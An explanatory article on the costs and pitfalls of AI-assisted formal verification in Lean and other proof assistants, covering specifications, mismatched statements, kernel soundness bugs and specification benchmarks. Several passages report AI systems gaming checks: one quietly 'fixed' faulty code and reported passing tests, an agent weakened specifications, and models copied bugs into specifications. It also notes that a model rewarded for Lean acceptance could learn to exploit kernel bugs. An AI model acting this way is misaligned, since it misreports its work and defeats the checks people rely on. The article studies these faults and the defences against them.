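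### What practitioners find hard

Before AI could do much of the proving, practitioners disagreed about which part of verification was hardest. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) is based on interviews with 29 people who prove programs correct with proof assistants or more automated tools. The researchers recruited mainly through professional contacts and excluded a 30th interviewee who lacked relevant experience. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered a success, a failure, and the parts of the work that were most difficult or took the longest. The researchers then labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

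| Point raised | Interviewees (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification requires a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Tool performance is a concern | 16 |
| Doing the proof is among the hardest parts | 12 |
| Maintaining proofs is a problem | 12 |
| Verification needs well-defined requirements | 11 |
| Requirements are hard to express formally | 7 |
| It is hard to make a specification neither too weak nor too strong | 5 |

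One interviewee called "transcribing the user intent" the bottleneck, because it was hard to put an idea into writing at all, even in ordinary language. Another found specifications harder to understand than code. Brugger and colleagues were surprised that specification was the bottleneck in some cases, but they didn't find that it was the bottleneck in most cases.

The counts show how many people brought up each point in a fairly open conversation, so they don't rank the problems by cost. The sample also leans towards researchers. Of the 30 original interviewees, 21 worked in academia or the public sector and 17 helped develop tools they used, though 27 of the interviews covered industrial projects.

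The study is most useful as a baseline. AI now helps with proofs and maintenance, and people need less expertise than before. But 11 interviewees said that verification depends on well-defined requirements, and it's much less clear how AI would help with those if the people who want the software haven't decided what it should do.

### What is a good specification?

In September 2025, researchers in software engineering and formal methods spent a week discussing specifications at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that researchers have built many tools that take a specification as input, but have paid less attention to where specifications come from. They typically assume that software engineers have already written the specifications, although many engineers have little training in writing them.

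The participants also disagreed about what a specification is. Some meant a description of how a program should behave. Others thought that almost anything produced during development could count, including the code itself. They decided it was more useful to discuss a specification's properties, such as whether it is formal or readable. But the field has no shared definitions of quality either, which makes it hard to estimate how long a good specification takes to write.

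One participant, Pamela Zave, gave a rare figure for how much work it takes to validate a specification. In Zave's formal model of network architecture, 62% of the code serves only to validate the model. If that were typical, the checks on a specification would be longer than the specification itself.

Another participant, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed, questioned the common view that writing a formal specification is a kind of translation. Translation is enough only if the English requirements already contain all the necessary information. If they don't, somebody has to make design decisions while writing the specification.

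Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay based on a talk from late 2024, suggests that the information needed to write a specification is often missing. A client asked for a specification of a giant system may produce two slides, or 7,000 pages of loosely structured prose. When Galois asks whether the system should allow a particular behaviour, the client often hasn't thought about it.

### Could something else remain the main cost?

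Kleppmann thinks specifications are vastly easier to write than handwritten proofs, and the seL4 figures support this. But their cost may still be high enough to affect whether verification is worthwhile. For example, a 10,000-line program's proof might cost $3.3 million by hand and $33,000 with AI. If the specification costs as much relative to the handwritten proof as it did on seL4, it adds about $175,000. Verification would then have to prevent about $208,000 of damage to pay for itself, which is more than six times the cost of the AI proof alone but far less than the cost of the handwritten proof.

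Lower costs have already made formal methods attractive to some companies. Jane Street, a trading firm, used to think that formal methods weren't worthwhile even for its most critical software. AI coding agents changed its view, and it is now building a team to work on these methods.

The xv6 record suggests that AI has made routine proof maintenance a small part of the work. The proofs are about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so almost any edit to the code affects them. The project moved to a new version of the code 26 times. For the 25 updates that Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure, repairs took 1.8% of the agents' total working time, with a median of 35 minutes and two prompts per update.

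But most of those changes were mechanical. The longest update took 12.2 hours, partly because a new check in the code also changed a specification. On seL4, making the specification suitable for a proof of confidentiality and repairing the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months, nearly as much work as the new proofs, which took 20.4. AI would reduce the work needed for such repairs, but someone would still have to work out how the specification should change.

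Tools could also be the main bottleneck. In its later essay on the last bottlenecks in verification, Galois calls for a single formal description of each major programming language and for compilers that come with proofs. This partly supports the argument about specifications, because a formal description of a language is itself a specification. But many projects can share that description, so no single project has to do all the work of writing it. The xv6 project, for example, reused the existing processor model.

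On harder tasks, proofs may still take most of the effort. *Vero* (2026) tested whether AI agents could verify whole software repositories against specifications that people supplied. The agents settled on an implementation early and spent the rest of their budget on proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were still writing proofs when time ran out. The best score on TLAPS-Bench, where the specifications were also given, was only 44%.

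### Why mathematics is a poor guide to software

AI's best-known proofs are of theorems whose statements mathematicians had already agreed on. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and its meaning hadn't changed when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026. Stating it in Lean took almost no effort because Mathlib already had the definitions, so nearly all the work was in the proof.

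This is partly a selection effect. A conjecture becomes famous only if mathematicians broadly agree on what it says. Some famous conjectures, like the Hodge conjecture, still take a lot of work to state in Lean. But even a long mathematical statement usually has experts who know what it should mean, and it doesn't need a model of a disk drive or a customer.

Compilers, small operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries are among the software most like mathematics in this respect, and Galois calls them "naturally formalizable". A compiler has to preserve the meaning of the program it translates, and that requirement changes little when engineers rewrite the compiler. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that someone who had never used a language model for formal proofs completed a set of compiler proofs with Claude Code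 in five days, or about 63 hours of active work.

Databases may also be relatively easy to specify. In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that databases share a small vocabulary of operations, such as storing and fetching a value. Databases also share standard guarantees such as *linearizability*, which means that each operation appears to happen at a single instant even when several overlap. Zheng and colleagues propose a library from which an AI agent could assemble a specification using parts that people have already checked. They haven't shown that it works at scale. When they gave an AI system $50 to build a fast data store without such a library, from requirements in ordinary English, it built one that lost some of its users' updates.

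The problem was much harder for PDF, even though the format has a published standard and many working programs. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so each reader tries to repair faulty files, but they do it in different ways. Galois couldn't classify most files in a large real-world collection as clearly good or bad. It spent several years on a formal specification, but the specification neither matched existing readers nor captured an agreed view of how they should behave. A better theorem prover couldn't have settled which reader's behavior was correct.

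Galois expects that if proofs become easy to produce, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and small kernel and then get stuck. This is too pessimistic if engineers accept less than a complete specification. The Rust compiler, for example, checks that ordinary Rust programs are free of memory errors, and the same specification works for all of them. A standard property like this takes very little work per program, but it leaves out whatever is particular to each one, such as whether a payroll program pays people the right amount.

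## How can a proof be valid and still not show what was claimed?

People usually want a valid proof to show more than its formal statement, such as that a paper's argument is correct or that a program is safe to run. These conclusions depend on parts of the trusted base that the kernel can't check. The kernel can also have bugs, but developers could fix the 2026 bugs quickly. Mismatches between the formal statement and the claim seem to be more common, and finding them takes careful reading.

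### Statements that don't match the claim

Kevin Buzzard's almost correct version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails when a, b and c are all zero. Any mathematician who knows Lean could see the mistake by reading two lines of code and correct it by requiring the three numbers to be positive.

A mismatch is harder to notice when the code proves a true and interesting theorem that isn't the paper's main one. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code, the code leaves out the main theorem. Xena gives the example of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the whole conjecture, but the main theorem in the code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard thinks even that is impressive and points out that OpenAI never claimed the code covered more. It seems to him that the company published while some of the formalizations were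 incomplete.

A Lean expert can usually settle such cases by comparing two short statements. The comparison takes much longer when Mathlib lacks the necessary concepts. Stating the Hodge conjecture, for example, required 10,000 lines of extra code. The file that states the classification of finite simple groups draws on more than 250,000 lines in over 900 files of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means. A reader can skip the other 98%, but the relevant lines would still fill 140 pages at 40 lines per page.

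An attempt to translate textbooks shows how badly formalization can go when nobody reads the statements. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes what Lean users found when they looked at the results. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. In the algebraic geometry folder, Brian Nugent found that the AI had apparently proved only what Mathlib already contained. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

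### Vacuous statements

A false statement does much more damage as an assumption than as a conclusion, because anything follows from a false assumption. Suppose somebody proves this theorem, using the misstated version of Fermat:

> If Fermat's Last Theorem holds, then this encryption program is secure.

The misstated version implies that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³, which is false. Lean can derive the program's security from that contradiction in about a line, whatever the program does. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the if–then statement is true. But the statement is *vacuous*, meaning it is true only because its condition never holds.

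Real examples are usually less obvious. A theorem might have a dozen conditions, two of which can't both be true, for instance that a list is empty and that it contains a certain customer's record. One good test is to construct an example and prove that it meets all the conditions.

Definitions can cause a similar problem. Bastounis and colleagues consider the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. If r is then defined as 1/(n + 1), r equals 1 in Lean, and Lean accepts a correct proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though the definition in the original text gives r no value.

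These default values are a deliberate convention, so that authors don't have to prove a minimum exists every time they mention one. The safeguard is to prove separately that the set isn't empty. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no algorithm could catch every such case, but a reader can ask for that proof in any particular theorem.

A common problem with proofs about programs is that they assume the code finishes. Max von Hippel and Quinn Dougherty warned in January 2026 that this assumption can make a proof basically useless. For example, if a specification only requires the output to be sorted if the program finishes, a program that runs forever meets it because it never produces any output. A separate proof that the program always finishes rules this out.

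### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The company published a long paper and a Lean proof. People have since questioned whether this was the problem mathematicians cared about, and whether the paper and the Lean code contain the same argument. Neither question casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked.

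According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded kinetic energy lasts forever. A second theorem covers flows that repeat in space. Both correspond to options in the official description of the problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

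*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that most people have in mind the version of the Navier-Stokes problem without an outside force, and that OpenAI won't claim the prize. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the proof as apparently eligible, but only through a controversial loophole. The formal statement can match the official wording perfectly and still not answer the question that many mathematicians wanted answered, and comparing the code with the wording wouldn't reveal this.

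Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but deny that it shows that the written proof is correct. When an AI agent turns a written proof into Lean, it typically uses the text as a guide and keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it. Lean doesn't check whether the code follows the text. If the text contains a mistake, the agent can produce code that Lean accepts only by departing from the text.

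They demonstrated this with a simple, true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have thought the original argument was right.

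Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the text of OpenAI's paper differs from the Lean code. One is a lemma that bounds the derivatives of an output function using the derivatives of an input function. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the input to bound m derivatives of the output, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5 and is therefore weaker.

This difference looks harmless. The paper writes the functions as sums of waves, each with a frequency k. With m + 4 derivatives under control, the size of each wave in the input shrinks at least as fast as 1/(1 + |k|)ᵐ⁺⁴. Taking m derivatives of the output uses up m of those powers, and the operation in the lemma uses up one more:

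> (m + 4) − m − 1 = 3

The frequencies form a two-dimensional grid, and a sum over such a grid converges if the power is greater than 2, so a power of 3 is enough. The Lean proof starts with one more derivative and ends with a power of 4. The functions are smooth, so a fifth extra derivative always exists.

The other mismatch is more substantial. The paper bounds a term involving the fluid's pressure as part of an argument that two solutions must be identical. The Lean proof uses different inequalities and reaches a different bound, which includes an extra quantity measuring how sharply the velocity changes. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare. The Lean code they examined doesn't check the paper's bound, though that bound may well be correct.

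When they put their concerns to ChatGPT, it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes, but checking the details by hand was slow and delicate. "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong," Hansen said, according to Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*. He added that they weren't calling it correct either.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly. It describes the code in its repository as formalizing the *results* in the paper. If "results" means the main theorems, a different proof of them is enough. But readers could easily take it to include the lemmas, which would make the description inaccurate.

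Other mathematicians have avoided this confusion by explaining how their written and Lean proofs are related. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier--Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), which also has both, warns that the Lean proof follows the written one at some steps and differs at others. Similarly, the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) groups OpenAI's manuscript with its other public records but doesn't treat them as equally validated.

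How much a mismatch matters depends on why somebody wants the proof. Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere, so a wrong lemma in the text could mislead them even if the theorem is true. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. A bank that wants reliable payment software has less reason to care about a mismatch, because it needs the theorem about its program to be true and relevant but doesn't need a readable proof.

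### Proofs about a different program

With software, the proof may also be about a different program from the one engineers meant to verify. To verify ordinary code in a proof assistant, they can translate it using a formal description of its programming language or rewrite it in the proof assistant's own language, but the theorem is then about the new version.

Von Hippel and Dougherty gave an early version of Google's Gemini a deliberately faulty insertion sort and asked it to write tests for the code. Gemini corrected the code while writing the tests, ran them on the corrected version, and reported that they passed. An AI can make the same mistake if it simplifies a complicated program before verifying it, and the bugs may well have been in the complicated parts.

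Engineers can avoid the translation by writing the program in Lean from the start. But the program still relies on Lean's compiler and its *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory and handles other basic tasks. One tester examined a program with Lean proofs and found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. The first left the program open to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a program unavailable to its users. Nobody had written a specification that ruled this out. The second was a memory error in the runtime, which is written in C++.

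Someone also has to decide how much of the machine to model. A proof about C code may assume that the compiler translates it correctly, that the chip behaves as its manual describes, and that memory keeps what the program stores there. The last assumption fails in a *Rowhammer* attack, in which repeatedly accessing one area of memory changes data in a neighbouring area. Modelling such effects makes the guarantee more realistic but gives people a longer formal statement to review.

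Another approach is to prove that the program works no matter how the lower layers behave. Such a proof gives a stronger guarantee, but many programs work only if the hardware behaves in a particular way.

Testing can reveal that a formal model doesn't match the program it represents, but it can't prove that the two always agree. Von Hippel and his co-authors built a formal model of GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a network, and compared it with the real implementation in the Go programming language, using both ordinary and randomly generated tests. The MIT researchers who verified xv6 tested their model in a similar way.

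### Bugs in Lean

A *soundness bug* lets a proof assistant accept a false theorem. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. According to Lean (2026), exploiting the bug required running such a program in the same process as the kernel, and an attacker who could do that already had simpler ways to cheat.

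The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. Kumar's proof had no missing steps and Lean accepted it, but it depended on the kernel not fully checking certain complicated definitions.

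*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that on 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, the statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from False, so the bug could have allowed a "proof" of any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* describes it as puzzling that a second checker, nanoda, also accepted Kumar's proof. Lean (2026) explains that nanoda didn't have the same bug, but that Kumar had also exploited an unrelated one in it.

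Checking a proof with two checkers protects better against mistakes than against cheating. An honest mistake gets through only if it happens to hit a fault in both checkers, which is very unlikely, but a cheat can look for a fault in each and exploit both in the same proof.

The two checkers can also share a weakness. Lean's developers describe a later bug where both the main kernel and nanoda accepted the same bogus proof. They believe that a third checker, lean4lean, doesn't have this bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes an effort to prove parts of that checker correct, and this work had already exposed one soundness bug in Lean.

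Faults outside the kernel can mislead users too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The security company found the fault, which was in a function that handles text, while using GPT-5.6 to review code. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 before the developers patched it.

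Proof assistants besides Lean have soundness bugs. In January 2026, Agda had 74 closed reports of them and 9 open ones. AI has made these bugs easier to find, and a model rewarded in training whenever Lean accepts its proof could also learn to exploit them.

A kernel bug is easier to recover from than a wrong specification. A formal proof is a file that anyone can recheck, so once developers fix the bug, the corrected kernel should reject any proof that depended on it and still accept the valid ones. If the specification is wrong, rechecking the proof gives the same misleading result.

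### Which checks catch which faults

No single check covers all of these faults, but several together cover most of them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent kernels | Bugs in Lean's own kernel | Shared bugs, or separate bugs that one proof exploits; wrong statements |
| Axiom report | Unfinished proofs and extra axioms | False conditions in the theorem's own statement |
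| Comparator | A changed statement, extra axioms and some tampering | A trusted statement that is itself wrong; some kernel bugs |
| Expert reading | Wrong, weak or vacuous statements | Kernel bugs |
| Tests on the real system | Differences between the model and the program | Rare behaviour that no test triggers |

On request, Lean produces an *axiom report*, a list of every axiom that a theorem depends on. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that Lean records the placeholder `sorry` as a special term, so the report reveals a gap even if it is deep inside a lemma. Most finished theorems depend on nothing beyond the three standard axioms. But the report lists only axioms, so it looks normal even if the author has put a false condition into the statement itself, as in the encryption example.

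The axiom of choice, a standard axiom, allows a proof that something exists without giving a way to compute it. Von Hippel and Dougherty warn that an AI may use it to make a proof easier when the user needed a method that a computer could run.

*Comparator*, a tool for checking proofs from people or AI systems that the user doesn't trust, automates several of these checks. The user puts a trusted statement of the theorem in one file, and the AI puts its proof in another. Lean's published configuration lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the proof may use, and the user can turn on nanoda as a second kernel. If an agent quietly weakened the specification, as Spiwack's sometimes did, its proof would fail the check because its theorem would no longer match the trusted one.

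Comparator can also check a proof separately from any program that ran while the AI's file was being processed, so Hulin's bug didn't affect it. It didn't protect against the bug Kumar found. The Lean project now tells users that some of the summer's bugs could get past Comparator unless users also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

All of this depends on the trusted statement being right. One Lean user writes the most important statements with as little AI help as possible, so that any mistakes are accidental rather than introduced by an AI system to get its proof accepted. Readers can also test a statement on simple cases. Putting zero into Buzzard's version of Fermat reveals the mistake immediately, and asking for the smallest member of an empty set shows the default value. A long list of definitions takes more work, because a reader has to check each one and make sure they fit together.

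## Can AI write and check the specifications too?

AI systems can write specifications for small programs and find many of the mistakes in them. But nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, so AI can reduce the work of checking but can't complete it.

A kernel can check a proof against its formal statement, but anyone checking a specification must compare it with a description of what people want, which is incomplete at best. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a user asks an AI to formalize the claim that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the AI writes "prime" instead of "odd". Both claims are true, and Lean will accept a correct proof of either. The mistake shows up only when somebody compares the Lean statement with the request.

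A specification is still easier to review than a set of tests. As Amrollahi and colleagues argue, its literal meaning isn't open to dispute, though reviewers may disagree about whether it captures the right intention.

### Ways to check a specification

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the example of a program that sorts every third item in a list. Counting from zero, it should sort the items in positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the rest alone. Given 9, 1, 5, 4, it should return 4, 1, 5, 9. Their specification has three conditions:

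- The output is a permutation of the input.
- The items in all other positions stay the same.
- The items in positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order.

The simplest check is to try examples. For the input 9, 1, 5, 4, the specification should accept 4, 1, 5, 9 and reject 9, 1, 5, 4. A specification without the permutation condition would pass both tests but would also wrongly accept 0, 1, 5, 0. Outputs that should be accepted test whether a specification is too strict, and outputs that should be rejected test whether it is too loose. *Spec-Harness* (2026) measures the two faults separately, which shows whether to loosen or tighten the specification.

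A specification usually can't be run like a program, so the checker puts an example's input and output into it and tries to prove the resulting statement. However many examples the checker tries, the results are only what *VerusEval* (2026) calls finite-sample evidence.

Deliberately broken programs are a good source of examples that a specification should reject. Yang and colleagues took a correct program, made a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and ran both versions on the same inputs. Wherever the outputs differed, the specification should reject the broken program's output.

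Amrollahi and colleagues wrote Lean specifications for six real bugs that developers had already fixed in popular Python libraries. Each specification accepts the fixed code and excludes the faulty code, which had passed the library's own tests. One bug was in a function that should return only the rearrangements of a list in which every item moves. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original, so for the list 1, 0 it wrongly included 1, 0, in which neither item has moved.

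The specification for that function requires every rearrangement the function accepts to move every item. This excludes the bug, but a function that accepted no rearrangements would also pass. Amrollahi and colleagues left this gap deliberately because they wanted to catch one particular fault. The six specifications were short, with a median of 28 lines, but the researchers chose them from about twenty attempts.

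Another method is to have two AI systems write specifications independently, then try to prove that the specifications are equivalent. If the proof fails, an AI can search for an example on which they differ. Suppose the request is "sort every third item", and one system counts from zero while the other counts from one. Given 9, 1, 5, 4, counting from zero produces 4, 1, 5, 9. Counting from one leaves the list unchanged, because the 5 is the only item in a position divisible by three. This method can't reveal a mistake that both systems make, and systems that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes.

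An AI can also translate the specification back into plain language for the user to compare with the original request. This would probably catch "prime" in place of "odd", especially if the translating AI hadn't seen the request. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that this translation may be unfaithful too. If the permutation condition were missing, an AI might still describe the specification as "sorts every third item", which is what the user expects to read.

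Finally, an AI can ask the user what they want. Somebody who has never seen Rocq can say whether 9, 1, 5, 4 should become 4, 1, 5, 9. The answer can supply information that the request left out, which none of the other methods can do alone. But asking helps only with the cases that someone thinks to ask about, so a good search for disagreements makes the questions more useful.

### A test of six models

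Yang and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, to test how well AI writes specifications. They gave six models a description of each problem and a correct program, and asked for a specification in Rocq. Experts spent several person-weeks writing and reviewing reference specifications for the same problems.

To pass, a specification first had to be valid Rocq code. An AI prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then tried to prove that the specification accepted the correct output for one example, and then for all the others, which averaged about 756 per problem. The prover had up to three attempts at each proof. Finally, the researchers tested the specification on ten wrong outputs from broken programs. The specification failed if the prover could show that it accepted any of them.

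| Author of specifications | Valid Rocq (of 164) | Passed first example | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 (28.05%) |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 (15.24%) |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 (14.63%) |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 (4.27%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 (1.83%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 (1.22%) |
| Human experts | – | 124 | 50 (30.49%) |

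The experts' specifications had been carefully reviewed, yet fewer than a third passed, so most of the failures were probably due to the prover rather than the specifications. Gemini's specifications did almost as well as the experts'.

Many of the models' failures were also fairly superficial. Rocq rejected 156 specifications from the three best models. Of these, 45% mixed up types, such as natural numbers and integers, and 22% failed to import a library. A model that received Rocq's error messages and could try again would probably fix many of these errors.

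The tests for loose specifications may have been too easy. Every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed the tests that used wrong outputs, so those tests eliminated none of them. Yang and colleagues think this is because simple programs leave little room for a specification to be too loose. Another possibility is that small random changes to a program rarely produce the outputs a loose specification would accept.

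The researchers also tried to prove the AI-written specifications equivalent to the human ones. They took the best passing AI specification for each problem, 59 in all. For 29 of these problems, the human specification had passed too. The prover proved equivalence for only 9 of the 29, or 31.0%. For another 3, it proved that one specification implied the other but couldn't prove the reverse. It proved neither direction for the remaining 17.

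The 69% of AI specifications without a full equivalence proof aren't necessarily wrong. Yang and colleagues examined the 3 half-proved pairs by hand and found that all of them were equivalent, so at least 12 of the 29 AI specifications matched the human ones. The other 17 may or may not match, since their proofs may have failed only because the prover wasn't good enough.

The same problem affects any benchmark that requires a proof of equivalence. CLEVER, an earlier benchmark in Lean, requires models to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden reference, and then write a verified program. Only 0.621% of attempts succeeded, too few to show which models write better specifications.

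Better provers should reduce this uncertainty. The strongest models in the study date from late 2025, and AI has become much better at proofs since then. A newer prover could settle more of the 17 undecided pairs by proving the two specifications equivalent or finding an output that only one of them accepts. Specifications would then be easier to check, even though proofs can't show what the user wanted.

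### Harder tests and lower scores

VERINA, the set of 189 Lean tasks that Amrollahi and colleagues used to test proofs, also tests how well models write specifications. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) explains that a specification passes only if it accepts every listed correct output and rejects every listed wrong one. The original benchmark listed an average of about 13 wrong outputs per problem.

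In *VeriScale*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) expanded this to about 1,114 per problem. They had several models write specifications, then had a stronger model write programs that gave wrong answers but still met those specifications. If a specification omitted the permutation condition, for example, the stronger model might write a program that puts zeros in every third position. The researchers kept the wrong answers and used them to test other models' specifications. The expansion, which also added many more correct outputs, cost $58.89 in model fees.

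GPT-5.5's score fell from 68.78% to 44.44%, so about 46 of the 130 specifications that had passed the original tests were wrong in ways those tests had missed.

*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) found the same problem with specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Its examples to reject come from a programming contest in which competitors try to break each other's programs. Adding them lowered every score:

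| Benchmark | Model | Original or accept-only tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | GPT-5.5 | 68.78% | 44.44% |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 78% |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 58% |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 51% |

The harder tests also widened the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 5 points behind on the easier tests and 20 points behind on the harder ones. For at least 86% of the problems, at least one model wrote a specification that passed every test, so having several models write specifications and comparing them may work much better than relying on one.

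On a smaller version of *VeriContest* (2026), another set of contest problems, GPT-5.5 scored 57.00% for writing specifications and 14.67% for writing proofs, so proofs were still harder for that model. It succeeded on only 6.33% of problems when it had to do the whole job. However, GPT-5.5 is no longer among the leading models, and contest problems come with unusually clear descriptions.

Models have had more trouble describing whole systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 26 system descriptions. With the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of the specifications passed a *model checker*, a program that explores a system's possible states. The other three methods scored zero, partly because of technical problems such as missing files. *TLA+-Bench*, a newer collection from Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026),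 has 403 reference specifications that have passed a model checker. It grades new specifications by running them, because a specification can closely resemble the reference and still be wrong.

### When the program has a bug

Yang and colleagues gave the models a correct program to work from. Engineers usually want verification because they don't know whether their program is correct, and in that case a specification that just describes what the program does is useless.

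In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested specifications that three models wrote for 1,403 C programs, 903 of them faulty. They gave each model the English requirement and the program, without saying whether the program worked. A good specification should make verification fail if the program is faulty.

For the faulty programs, the models wrote a specification that was faithful to the requirement only 24–26% of the time. In about 7% of cases the verifier accepted the faulty program, and in most of those the model had copied the bug into the specification. The other specifications were invalid, wrong in some other way, or too hard to classify. GPT-5.5 wrote 303 that the researchers couldn't classify, so its true rate may be considerably higher than 26%. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning,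 which probably lowered the scores.

One of the correct programs shows why successful verification is a poor way to grade a specification. The program counts the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern using the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote a specification that repeated the formula. The verifier accepted it immediately, but this was no evidence that the formula was right. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it wrote a better specification, which described the pattern as starting with one cell and gaining 4(n − 1) more at step n. The verifier couldn't prove that the formula matched this specification, because the proof needed induction.

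Wang and colleagues gave the models the verifier's messages and let them revise their work for up to three rounds, but this raised the overall success rate on faulty programs only from 25% to 29%. GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. If the program is wrong, a model trying to make verification succeed may change the specification to match the bug.

Models may be better at judging programs by reasoning in plain English than by writing formal specifications. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5 reasoned through each program step by step. It recognised 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly approved 6.4% of the faulty ones. When it wrote specifications instead, the verifier could confirm only about 25% of the correct programs. Plain-English reasoning doesn't guarantee that a program is correct, but it could help people decide which specifications to examine.

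### ARIA's planned tools

As part of Safeguarded AI, ARIA is funding tools to help people write and check specifications. In its May 2026 plan, ARIA recognises that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to examine carefully.

The *elicitation* tools should help people work out and express what they want, including knowledge that is hard to put into words or spread across several people. The *auditing* tools should look for unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a specification and show them to reviewers. ARIA also wants tools that let people move between ordinary language, diagrams and formal specifications.

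Some of the work concerns disagreements between people about what a specification should require. A specification for a power grid might have to set an acceptable risk of blackouts and determine whose supply to protect first. Groups may want different things, so even a perfect translation of one group's wishes wouldn't settle the question. ARIA is interested in ways for the people affected to deliberate together, and in mathematical methods for combining their preferences when those preferences are only partly known.

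ARIA also plans to check specifications and models while they are in use. If observations from the real system stop fitting the mathematical model, monitoring software should warn people that the proof may no longer apply. The tools part of the programme was fully funded by May, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The benchmark results suggest that the auditing tools will need to search hard for counterexamples, because easy tests miss many loose specifications.

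### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation into a formal language is harder than any computational problem. Their theorem, however, applies to a translator that must meet a very demanding standard.

Their argument builds on the kind of definition they used to show how Lean's default values can mislead. Such a definition sets a number equal to the smallest n for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. They require a faithful translator to recognise when no such n exists and refuse to translate the text.

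For any computer program, mathematicians can construct an equation with nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program finishes on input n. If the equation has no solution for some n, the program runs forever on that input. A translator that refused exactly when it should could therefore determine, for any program, whether that program finishes on *every* input.

No algorithm can always tell whether a program finishes on every input. Even telling whether it finishes on one given input, which is known as the *halting problem*, is impossible in general. Someone with a device that solved the halting problem could test the inputs one at a time, and would eventually find one on which the program runs forever, if there was one. If there wasn't, they would go on testing forever. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method using the device would always work either.

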